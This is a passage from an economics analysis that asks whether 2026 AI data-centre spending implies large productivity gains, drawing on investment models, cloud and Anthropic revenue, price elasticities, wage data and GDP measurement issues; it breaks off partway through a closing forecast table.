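Companies may spend because they fear falling behind. In April Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta did not have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*, yet Meta raised its spending forecast the same day. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of winning all of it. Each can justify spending $400 billion, so together they could spend $2 trillion, twice what the market is worth. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in which such races lead to too much investment.

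A company may also invest in AI to defend its existing business. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that growth in Google's search and related revenue slowed from 19 per cent to 12 per cent in two quarters as users turned to its Gemini summaries. Alphabet would have reason to invest heavily in AI to protect that business even if AI added nothing to total advertising.

Easy finance is another explanation for the spending. Until recently the companies paid for data centres mostly out of profits, so no outside investor had to approve the plan. But the four largest companies' free cash flow, the cash left after expenses and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Those four and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion by selling shares. If lenders or shareholders lose patience,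 spending will fall even if AI is as useful as managers hoped.

The same order can appear in several companies' figures. Anthropic has promised Google about $121 billion and Amazon about $110 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Google can count the promise in its order backlog, then record capital expenditure when it builds the capacity. Adding Anthropic's commitment, Google's backlog and Google's spending would count one data centre three times. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so some of the money Anthropic pays it may have come from Amazon's own investment.

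Capital expenditure totals avoid most of this double counting. When Microsoft rents computing from CoreWeave, a company that owns data centres, Microsoft records an operating cost and only CoreWeave records the investment.

These explanations weaken the inference but do not invalidate it. If heavy spending is 90 per cent likely when downstream bottlenecks are about to ease and 50 per cent likely when they are not, the likelihood ratio is 1.8. Observing heavy spending would then raise a forecaster's probability that the bottlenecks will ease from 30 to 44 per cent. The 90 and 50 per cent figures are invented, but a much higher ratio would be hard to justify because fear of falling behind could lead firms to spend heavily in either case.

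### The productivity gain that would justify it

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to be for the spending to make sense. Their model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else, and each produces

Y = z^(2/3) · K^(1/3)

where K is the sector's capital and z its productivity. A company adds capital until one more dollar earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors require. It follows that the best amount of capital is proportional to z. If productivity doubles, companies want twice as much capital, so an observer can work backwards from capital to the productivity that managers must believe in.

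The authors assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced this loss. The stock was therefore 155/0.25, or $620 billion. They then suppose that productivity jumped by a factor m before 2024. Companies raise the stock to 620m in the first year and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three. Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion in the table for 2025 to 2027 plus 2024's $226 billion gives

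620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 0.75m) = 2,452

so m is 2.69. This is the paper's headline figure, a 2.7-fold rise in AI-sector productivity. It comes entirely from spending. No measurement of output enters the calculation.

In the model, the AI sector made up 3.1 per cent of the economy before the jump. Multiplying its output by about 2.7 adds roughly 5 per cent to GDP by 2030. The model also includes possible further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 per cent chance.

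| Further jumps | Probability | GDP gain from AI by 2030 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8 points |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 8.3 points |

Only the first row rests on the investment data. The 50 per cent figure was chosen because it expresses maximum uncertainty, so the other rows show what would happen if more jumps came, without evidence that they will. The first row's 0.8 points is still about eleven times Acemoglu's yearly figure and about half of Goldman Sachs's.

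The 2.7 depends on several inputs. The authors calculated the second row below, and the others follow from their formulas.

| Change to the assumptions | Rise in AI productivity |
|---|---|
| As published | 2.7-fold |
| AI capital loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2-fold |
| Spending in 2027 is the same as in 2026 | 2.4-fold |
| Higher prices account for 13% of spending in 2026 and 2027 | 2.5-fold |
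| Investors' required return fell from 15% to 5% | 1.7-fold |

The last row tests whether cheap finance alone could explain the spending. Without any rise in productivity, the required return would have to be about −4 per cent, so cheap finance can't be the full explanation. Managers could still be wrong about the technology, and the authors acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble. When they apply the formula to each company separately, the implied gain ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. These companies sell similar services using similar chips, so much of that range must reflect their strategies and how little they spent in 2022.

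For the bottleneck debate, the most important assumption is that GDP is the sum of the two sectors' output. Extra AI output then adds to GDP at an unchanged price, however much of it there is. Under the constant-elasticity formula with s = 0.031 and σ = 0.5, a 2.7-fold rise in AI output adds 2.0 per cent to GDP, and two further jumps bring the total gain to only 3.0 per cent, compared with 58 per cent when the two sectors' output is summed. The paper recognises that AI and physical production may be complements, but it represents this only through the chance that further jumps never happen.

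Under the same formula, if σ = 0.5 and AI stays confined to the same tasks, its share of spending would fall from 3.1 to 1.2 per cent as it became abundant, and the sector's revenue would drop by about 60 per cent. This is a problem for the bottleneck argument, because managers who expected such a drop would not have quadrupled investment. The spending therefore suggests that managers expect AI to take over many new tasks or to replace other inputs easily, and their revenue will show whether they are right.

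### A break-even calculation

The revenue that $100 billion of data centres needs can be estimated by assuming that the servers last five years, the buildings last 20, and investors want a 10 per cent return. Alphabet spends about 65 per cent of its infrastructure budget on servers and networks and 35 per cent on data centres.

1. Servers lose 65/5, or $13 billion, of their value each year.
2. Buildings lose 35/20, or $1.75 billion.
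3. The return on $100 billion is $10 billion, which makes $24.75 billion in all.
4. If running costs take 40 per cent of revenue, the other 60 per cent has to cover this, so revenue must be 24.75/0.6, or about $41 billion a year.

This requirement is for the first year, and the return shrinks as the owner recovers the money. Equal yearly payments over the assets' lives would lower the figure to about $35 billion, but the assumptions affect it more than this adjustment does.

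| Assumption | Revenue needed per $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Servers last 6 years, as Alphabet assumes | $38 billion |
| Servers last 5 years | $41 billion |
| Servers last 3 years | $56 billion |
| Servers last 5 years, and running costs take 60% of revenue | $62 billion |

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft sell computing through their cloud businesses, so their sales can be compared with these figures. Excluding Meta, the companies in the Wall Street Journal count spent about $338 billion in 2025, which requires about $140 billion of yearly revenue. Their cloud sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about $110 billion, up $39 billion from a year earlier. That increase is about $157 billion at a yearly rate, so sales growth has roughly matched the revenue that the 2025 spending requires.

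The 2026 spending is harder to cover. To cover the three companies' $590 billion, annual cloud sales would have to rise by $243 billion, or 55 per cent, from their present rate of $440 billion. They grew 56 per cent over the past year. If the companies then spend the $790 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect in 2027, sales would have to grow by almost another 50 per cent. Amazon, the largest of the three, expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, so the other two would have to grow faster.

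The comparison is rough. Amazon's spending includes warehouses, some new servers only replace old ones, and much cloud revenue is unrelated to AI. Some cloud customers are AI developers who pay with their investors' money. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI in a single quarter. A better test is whether the AI developers' own customers pay enough.

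Anthropic's share-sale documents allow such a test. In the third quarter of 2025 its revenue was $1.4 billion. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached $11.6 billion, and in the third it was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of the business's performance, because most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

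Anthropic has also committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, but the payments run until 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Computing and infrastructure cost $10 billion in the third quarter, or 59 per cent of revenue. If that share stays the same, the revenue Anthropic needs depends on how early the payments fall due:

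- Spread evenly over 19 years, they come to $47 billion a year and need $80 billion of revenue. The third quarter's rate was already $68 billion.
- Spread over the first six years, they come to $149 billion a year and need about $250 billion, nearly four times that rate.

Anthropic's payments for the next 12 months are known to be about $70 billion. Keeping them at the same share of revenue would require about $119 billion in revenue, or growth of about 24 per cent a quarter. Revenue grew 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. If growth slowed to 15 per cent a quarter, revenue would be about $98 billion. Anthropic could still pay, since it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it would be using investors' money.

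Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in revenue over the past year, up from 950, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This is good evidence that some firms have moved well beyond experiments. It is less clear how much of the revenue will last, because some buyers use Claude's answers to train competing models, a practice Anthropic is trying to limit.

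### Reading split signals

Spending alone can't show whether supply or demand is the bottleneck. A forecaster also needs to know whether new capacity opens on time, whether customers use it, and what it rents for.

| Spending | New capacity | Rents | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Opens late and fills at once | Rise | Supply binds |
| Rises | Opens on time and stands idle | Fall | Demand binds |
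| Rises | Opens on time and fills | Fall | Neither binds, and computing is getting cheaper |
| Falls | Opens late and fills at once | Rise | Supply or finance binds |

Microsoft belonged in the last row in October. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because companies that rent computing to it would deliver late. Sales at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48 per cent, more than analysts expected. If customers had lost interest, sales growth would probably have slowed too. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, up from $45.2 billion in the third, and more again in early 2027. If that spending has not appeared by the summer of 2027, late delivery will look doubtful as the explanation for the cut.

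Idle chips suggest weak demand only if they have power and their owner is cutting the rental price. The racks that Amazon stored, for example, were idle because its sites had no electricity.

The price of computing can also rise while the price of AI services falls. In the third quarter, Anthropic ran short of computing and bought $5 billion of it on short contracts, which cost much more than its long ones. Over the same quarter, lower prices and discounts for its customers reduced its revenue by about $600 million, or 3.5 per cent. Someone who looked only at the price of AI services might conclude that demand was weak, although Anthropic had more customers than it could serve.

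A fair test of the claim that demand will be the bottleneck is whether, in some quarter before the end of 2028, the four largest companies' combined capital expenditure and one-year chip rents are both lower than a year earlier. The chance of this is perhaps one in four. Cloud sales need two more years of very fast growth and investors are already uneasy, but customers are currently using nearly all the capacity the companies can build.

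### Railways and fibre

Investors have sometimes been right about a technology but wrong about its timing. American railways grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 in 1916, then shrank to about 93,000 by 2020. Wachter and Wachter treat this as an encouraging precedent, because owners abandoned the track decades after the boom, when cars and lorries had replaced trains. But many investors lost their money much sooner, when railways that owned about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1893. Most of those railways' trains kept running.

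A huge investment can be useful without changing the growth rate much. The railways' effect on the economy was smaller than the scale of building suggests. Wachter and Wachter point out that American income per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, but that is only 1.7 per cent a year, slightly below the long-run average. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that moving farm goods without railways would have cost the country less than 3 per cent of national income in 1890, because canals and wagons could have carried much of the freight.

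Fibre-optic cable is the clearer case of bad timing. In the late 1990s telephone companies laid cable across the United States on the widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles once a year grows eightfold in that time and takes 11 years to grow 2,000-fold. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt in 2002.

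Building too early would cost AI companies more than it cost telecom companies. Telecom cable still worked when the traffic arrived, and later owners bought it cheaply. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, a company that buys them eight years before demand arrives will be left with a tenth of their original value. Buildings and grid connections, about a third of the cost of an AI data centre, would last longer.

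### What interest rates and share prices imply

Bond and share prices reflect the expectations of many more people than the managers of five companies. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so interest rates should rise when investors expect fast growth. Under the Ramsey rule, a standard formula, the interest rate after inflation equals expected growth divided by people's willingness to postpone spending, plus their impatience. If impatience is 2 per cent and willingness is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a rate of 4 per cent, and growth of 20 per cent gives 22 per cent.

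In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this rule and the low level of long-term interest rates to argue that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy soon. They added that people who expected AI to kill everyone would also stop saving, so low rates counted against that forecast too. The 30-year rate after inflation was 2.7 per cent in May 2026. If investors were sure that growth would jump from 2 to 20 per cent ten years from now, the rule would put that rate near 16 per cent.

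Low rates are much weaker evidence against a growth boom that investors consider merely possible. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI eventually raises expected growth to about 7 per cent a year through rare, unpredictable jumps. The safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, because investors who can't count on a jump still want safe savings. The rise is about 2 points if investors dislike risk only a little and 0.1 if they dislike it a lot. Faster growth would also make government debt safer, which could lower the rates on it.

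In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. By the reasoning above, investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Neither fits the view that each new model brought an economic explosion closer. But there were few releases, and other news also moves bond yields over a few weeks.

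Share prices seem to reflect more optimism. Wachter and Wachter note that dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06 per cent of share prices in May 2026. They assume that shareholders want a return of 7.7 per cent a year, which is 5 points more than the 2.7 per cent on safe bonds. Growth in dividends has to supply the rest of that return, which they round to 7 per cent a year for ever. They attribute all of this growth to AI, and derive from it a 4 per cent yearly chance of another productivity jump after 2030.

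This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If shareholders want only 3 percentage points more than bonds pay, the implied growth is 4.6 per cent. Companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, and if buybacks equal dividends, the implied growth in total dividends falls to 3.6 per cent. The method also failed in an earlier boom. In the summer of 2000 the dividend yield was about 1.1 per cent and long-term bonds paid about 4 per cent after inflation, so the original calculation would have implied growth of nearly 8 per cent a year, but dividends grew by about 1 per cent a year after inflation over the following decade.

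High prices for AI companies may not reflect high expected growth. The economist Andrew Chen models the arrival of superhuman AI as a disaster for ordinary investors. Someone who fears losing their job to AI might buy AI shares as insurance, even at a price that expected profits don't justify.

Investors reacted more cautiously to the October results. Alphabet's shares fell 13 per cent in one day after it reported more spending, negative free cash flow and slower growth in search. Microsoft's shares rose in after-hours trading. Martin reports in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* that investors seemed more worried about how companies were paying for AI than about demand for it.

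## Testing the argument against spending, wages and output

Capital spending and share prices reflect what managers and investors expect from AI. Researchers can also test the weak-link argument against actual customer spending, wages and output.

If weak links hold, a task that gets cheaper should take a shrinking share of spending. This prediction comes from the constant-elasticity formula. Suppose AI makes one group of work, A, 100 times cheaper relative to all other work, B. At σ = 0.5, buyers use ten times as much of A relative to B, so relative spending on A falls to a tenth. At σ = 1, they use 100 times as much and relative spending stays the same. At σ = 1.5, they use 1,000 times as much and relative spending rises tenfold.

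The prediction for pay is easier to get wrong. In the table's scenario, A starts at 30 per cent of spending and becomes ten times as plentiful, while the same people keep doing B.

| σ | Output | A's share of spending | Pay for B's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 30% to 4% | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 2.0 times | stays at 30% | 2.0 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 30% to 58% | 1.6 times |

Pay for B's work rises in every row because more of A makes an hour of B more useful. Whether pay rises faster or more slowly than output depends on the elasticity. A forecaster should therefore compare pay with output per hour, rather than count every rise in nurses' pay as evidence for weak links. People whose own work moves into group A do worse, because they can't charge more than the machine's work costs.

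The table also assumes that A stays the same set of tasks. If AI keeps taking over new ones, spending on A can rise even when σ is low. *Data-Driven Automation* models tasks as complements, yet capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent because machines take over new tasks faster than the old ones lose value. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, as Markus' Academy summarises them, labour's share falls to zero if machines take every task, capital's share falls to zero if people keep some tasks for ever, and capital keeps about a third if the human tasks dwindle but never disappear. Weak links could therefore exist even if AI's share rises, but a falling share despite heavy use would be good evidence for them.

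### What falling prices have done to spending

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI model answered 75 per cent of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the five tests, the price of a fixed level of performance fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

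How fast AI prices fall depends on the test and on how long ago a model first reached a given score. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. They fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI tracked AI prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier ones, and its series for ordinary computing stops in 2001. Both choices affect the comparison with other technologies more than they affect the recent rate.

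Spending rose while prices fell. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. If the price falls 13-fold and spending triples, the quantity rises 3 × 13 = 39-fold. The implied elasticity is ln 39 / ln 13, or about 1.4.

*Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), gives a second estimate. The lowest price per unit of text from a model of a given ability fell 35-fold a year, but answers became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a finished answer fell about 16-fold a year. US spending on AI computing grew 2.4-fold a year.

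| Price fall in a year | Growth in spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 3-fold (OpenAI) | 1.4 |
| 13-fold | 4-fold (Anthropic) | 1.5 |
| 16-fold | 2.4-fold (Korinek and McKelvey) | 1.3 |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues' low end) | 3-fold | 1.7 |

Every row is above 1, as it must be whenever spending rises while the price falls. These figures measure demand for AI services while people are still adopting them, so they don't show that σ is above 1 or that AI faces no ceiling.

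Customers would have bought more AI in 2026 even at 2025 prices, because more of them had found a use for it. Suppose the true price elasticity is 0.5. A 13-fold price fall would then raise use 3.6-fold and cut spending to 28 per cent of its old level. For spending to triple instead, demand at any given price must have grown 11-fold in the year. That is a large increase, but it is possible, since Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Spending data alone cannot separate this shift in demand from the response to price.

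Many customers also don't get the 13-fold price fall. A firm that moves to each new model may pay much the same per task every year and get better work. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Dividing by the 13-fold fall therefore gives the wrong elasticity for these customers. The computing bills of OpenAI and Anthropic also include research done in the hope of future sales.

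Finally, much of the new spending replaces a person doing the same task. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a survey of 1,106 employed Americans in which one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. This shows that AI and people can replace each other within a task, whereas the elasticity σ describes how far extra drafting can make up for a shortage of checking.

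Measuring σ would take spending records for both kinds of task in the same place. For example, a billing department might spend 40 per cent of its budget on drafting invoices and 60 per cent on settling disputes before AI makes drafting ten times cheaper relative to the wages of the people who settle disputes. If drafting then takes 17 per cent of the budget, σ is about 0.5, and if it still takes 40 per cent, σ is 1. The department should have adopted AI some years earlier, so that the result does not reflect the initial rush of use. The two groups of tasks must stay the same, and the price should have fallen for a reason unrelated to the department, such as a new competitor among AI suppliers. Surveys record whether firms use AI, but few record how they divide a budget between tasks.

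### Computers as a precedent

Jones and Tonetti cite computers as evidence that σ is below 1. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US private business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 per cent. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

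The fall in computers' share supports an elasticity below 1, but not one as low as the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. If computing has become 100 times cheaper since 2000 relative to everything else, the fall in the share from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent implies an elasticity of about 0.92. A 10-fold fall in price would imply 0.84, and a 1,000-fold fall 0.95. If the elasticity were 0.3 and computers did a fixed set of tasks, a 100-fold fall in price would have cut their share to about 0.2 per cent.

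New uses probably explain the difference. Firms kept giving computers work that people or paper had done before, which held the share up. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between capital and labour is higher than σ when firms can automate more tasks, so they treat published estimates of that elasticity as an upper limit on σ. The average in one review of those estimates is 0.3, while other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. We can't tell from the history of computers whether σ is 0.3 or 0.8. When AI does 30 per cent of the work, the ceiling is 1.17 if σ is 0.3 and 4.2 if it is 0.8.

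Computers' share of spending peaked around 2000. Anyone who measured demand for computers in 1998 would have found spending rising as prices fell, and could have concluded that the share would keep growing. AI could now be at the stage computers had reached in 1998.

### Pay and jobs

AI Frontiers suggests watching wages by occupation. If copywriters' pay falls while pay for nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds steady, AI is automating only easy tasks, as Acemoglu expects. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain, AI is moving into hard tasks too. AI Frontiers reported in May 2026, without giving figures, that the gaps were not shrinking.

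That is mild evidence for the sceptics, but the test is flawed because many of the people whose work AI does best, such as programmers and lawyers, earn more than nurses. If AI took over desk work and left nursing unchanged, the pay gap between them would also shrink. A better test would compare occupations that paid about the same in 2022 but differ in how much of their work AI can do.

Even that comparison should separate jobs that AI does in part from jobs it does entirely. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones attributes this to weak links, because reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. A driverless car does all of an Uber driver's work, so he expects drivers' pay to fall.

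Partly automating a job can raise its pay if demand for the work grows enough. Suppose software takes over three-quarters of a radiologist's work, so that she can handle four times as many patients. If the fee per patient halves and four times as many patients come, her income doubles. If only twice as many come, hospitals need half as many radiologists. Radiologists' rising pay since 2016 is weak evidence for this mechanism, because software has taken over much less than three-quarters of their work and an ageing population needs more scans.

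The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts labour's share of income in American business at 53.0 per cent, near its lowest since records began in 1947. In the simple model with σ below 1 and a fixed set of automated tasks, the share should be rising. But prices explain most of its recent drop. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that business prices rose 4.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter while labour costs per unit of output rose 1.4 per cent, and that difference alone lowers labour's share by nearly two percentage points. Output per hour grew at an ordinary pace, so it is hard to attribute the drop to AI.

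The evidence on jobs is just as open to interpretation. The same figures show that hours worked in American business rose only 0.7 per cent between early 2024 and mid-2026, while output rose 6 per cent. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing workers, but also with an ageing workforce or lower immigration. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a Wall Street Journal survey in which prominent economists split almost evenly on whether AI is already reducing employment. Jason Furman put the overall effect at "small to zero", while David Autor expects effects within five to ten years.

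A gap that opened after 2022 between office jobs and other work has several possible causes, and they arrived almost together:

- OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.
- The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to above 5 per cent between March 2022 and July 2023, which hit fast-growing technology firms hard.
- Many of those firms were also shedding people they had hired during the pandemic.
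- From 2022, American tax law made companies spread the deduction for software development over at least five years, which made programmers more expensive to employ.

Programmers are exposed to all four factors, and output could help to separate them. If AI replaced workers, firms with fewer programmers should still produce as much software. If firms cut back because of higher interest rates or taxes, their output should fall along with their headcount. The tax change applied only to American taxpayers, so a similar gap in Britain or Germany would suggest another cause. There is little direct evidence so far that AI has replaced workers. In the Census supplement, AI had led to job cuts at only 2 per cent of the firms using it.

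### How large an effect would stand out

American output per hour outside farming grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same as its average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019. That increase of 0.7 percentage points is about the size that some forecasters expect from AI, but the period since 2019 includes several years in which hardly any firm used generative AI.

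Quarterly growth is noisy. In the ten quarters to mid-2026, the annual rate for business as a whole ranged from −1.0 to 5.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If quarters are independent, the average of eight of them has a standard error of 2/√8, or 0.7 points. An AI effect would have to be about twice the standard error, or 1.4 points a year, to stand out after two years.

This assumes a known growth rate without AI, which forecasters don't have. Economists still dispute why growth averaged 0.6 points less in 2007–2019 than over the long run, so the last column treats those 0.6 points as a second source of error.

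| Years of data | Smallest visible effect, baseline known | Smallest visible effect, baseline uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points a year | 2.3 points a year |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The figures in the first row are probably too high, because weak and strong quarters tend to offset each other. Growth measured over a full year stayed between 2.0 and 3.3 per cent in the same ten quarters. The figures in the last column hardly improve with time, because we can't observe what would have happened without AI, however much data we collect. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points would be barely detectable after a decade, while Acemoglu's 0.07 points and Jones and Tonetti's historical path would never be detectable. Coey notes that the historical path leaves output 4 per cent higher by 2040, which is about 0.3 points a year.

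Revisions to the productivity data add to the noise. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year, mostly because it had lowered its estimates of hours worked. That increase of 0.2 percentage points is about three times Acemoglu's estimated yearly effect. The bureau also raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent three months after first publishing it.

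### Investment that the accounts miss

Optimists can explain weak productivity figures with what Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new technology spends working hours retraining people and redesigning jobs. Statisticians count those hours as an input but don't count the resulting improvements to the firm as an output, so measured productivity falls. Later the firm produces more without that extra work, and measured productivity rises above the true figure.

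For example, a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of services a year. It takes five people off their usual work to rebuild its billing around AI, and sales fall to $9.5 million. Measured productivity drops 5 per cent, even though the five have built a useful system. The following year they return to their usual work, the new system raises sales to $10.8 million, and measured productivity rises almost 14 per cent, but the real gain since before the rebuild is 8 per cent.

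This effect is limited because it depends on how fast the hidden investment grows. To hide a gain of 1.5 points a year for three years, annual uncounted investment would have to rise by 4.5 per cent of GDP, or about $1.4 trillion. That is nearly twice what the five largest builders of AI infrastructure are spending on capital projects in 2026. Executives use AI for an hour and a half a week, so hidden investment on that scale is unlikely. A tenth of that amount is plausible and would hide about 0.15 points a year.

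Statisticians have also begun to count some of the output they used to miss. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* points out that a 2013 revision added research and other intellectual property to American GDP, which raised the figures for the 1990s. SemiAnalysis suggests that unmeasured AI output could become most of economic activity. If that is right, the output should eventually show up in other records, for example as shorter working hours or better health.

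### The missing income from Nvidia

US GDP statistics contain a well-documented error. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) describes a case in which Nvidia designs a chip in the United States, pays a foreign firm $10,000 to make it, and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company that builds servers. An American data centre then buys the chip, inside a server, for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, but customs officials record no export because the chip was never shipped out of the United States.

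| Per chip | What GDP should include | What GDP includes |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | +$30,000 | 0 |

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed to Epoch AI that it lacks the data to record these sales. Taiwan's accounts also leave them out, as they should, so the value appears in no country's GDP. Epoch AI estimates that US growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points higher than the published figure. Because business produces about three-quarters of GDP, the correction would raise productivity growth by about 0.4 points, from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent.

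If Nvidia's profits keep growing at their recent rate, the error from leaving out its income could reach almost 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028, as large as the smallest AI effect visible in two years of data. Forecasters who plan to judge a growth forecast in 2028 should therefore say now whether they will add the missing income. Gross domestic income is an alternative that includes Nvidia, because it adds up wages, profits and taxes, but it has errors of its own and was 0.9 per cent below GDP in early 2026.

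Fortune (2025) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had raised "true GDP" by $160 billion since 2022, most of it missing from official figures. Goldman Sachs attributes the gap to a different rule, under which a chip counts only when somebody buys the final product that contains it. The two estimates cover much of the same chip revenue, so adding them would count that revenue twice.

Neither correction helps much in judging whether weak links hold back the economy. Nvidia's income comes from making AI equipment, and it would be just as large if the data centres using its chips never raised anyone's productivity.

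### "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey measure the AI industry as if it were an island country that holds all the data centres and AI laboratories, imports electricity and human labour, and exports AI services. The island's GDP is what it sells plus what it invests in new models, minus its imports. They estimate this at $42 billion for 2023 and $251 billion for 2025, about 0.8 per cent of American GDP. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though the paper was separate from that job.

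The method relies on rough assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey start from data centres' electricity use, work out how many chips it could run, and multiply that number by chip rents. Because companies rarely publish the figures, they assume that half of the computing serves customers and half trains models. They also assume that AI companies charge customers 1.5 times the cost of the computing.

Adjusted for quality, the island's output grew about 27-fold in each of 2024 and 2025. At 2023 prices, its 2025 output would have been worth $31 trillion, more than the American economy produced in 2023. Nobody would have paid 2023 prices for that much text, so the figure measures the quantity of AI output and is a poor guide to its value. Korinek and McKelvey make a similar point by comparing AI to a country that exports far more every year while its export prices collapse.

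As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI's better quality would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if it had passed straight through to final products. The constant-elasticity formula gives much less. AI GDP was about 0.35 per cent of American GDP in 2024, so a 27-fold increase in its output would add about 0.3 per cent to GDP if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and 1.2 per cent if it is 1. Even these figures assume that a higher test score makes an answer proportionally more useful, which they doubt.

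They agree with earlier studies that mismeasurement of the internet was too small to explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. They think AI could be different later, because it may replace labour instead of helping it. A new AI model now competes mainly with last year's model, which pushes prices down. They argue that once AI competes with human wages, its price should fall more slowly and its growth should start to show in GDP, perhaps abruptly. A forecaster could watch for a slower price fall in Roodman and Bye's price series. Weaker competition among AI companies would also slow the fall, so it would count as evidence only if spending on AI kept rising too.

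### What each camp should see by 2028

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of 30 per cent in 2040. If growth rose to that level by the same proportion each year from about 2.5 per cent now, it would be only 3.6 per cent in 2028. Output in 2028 will therefore be a poor test of even some very optimistic forecasts, and tests will have to rely more on spending and wages.

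| Forecast | Productivity growth, 2027–28 | AI spending | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small effects (Acemoglu) | About 2% a year | Slows soon and stays below computers' peak share | Little relation to AI use |
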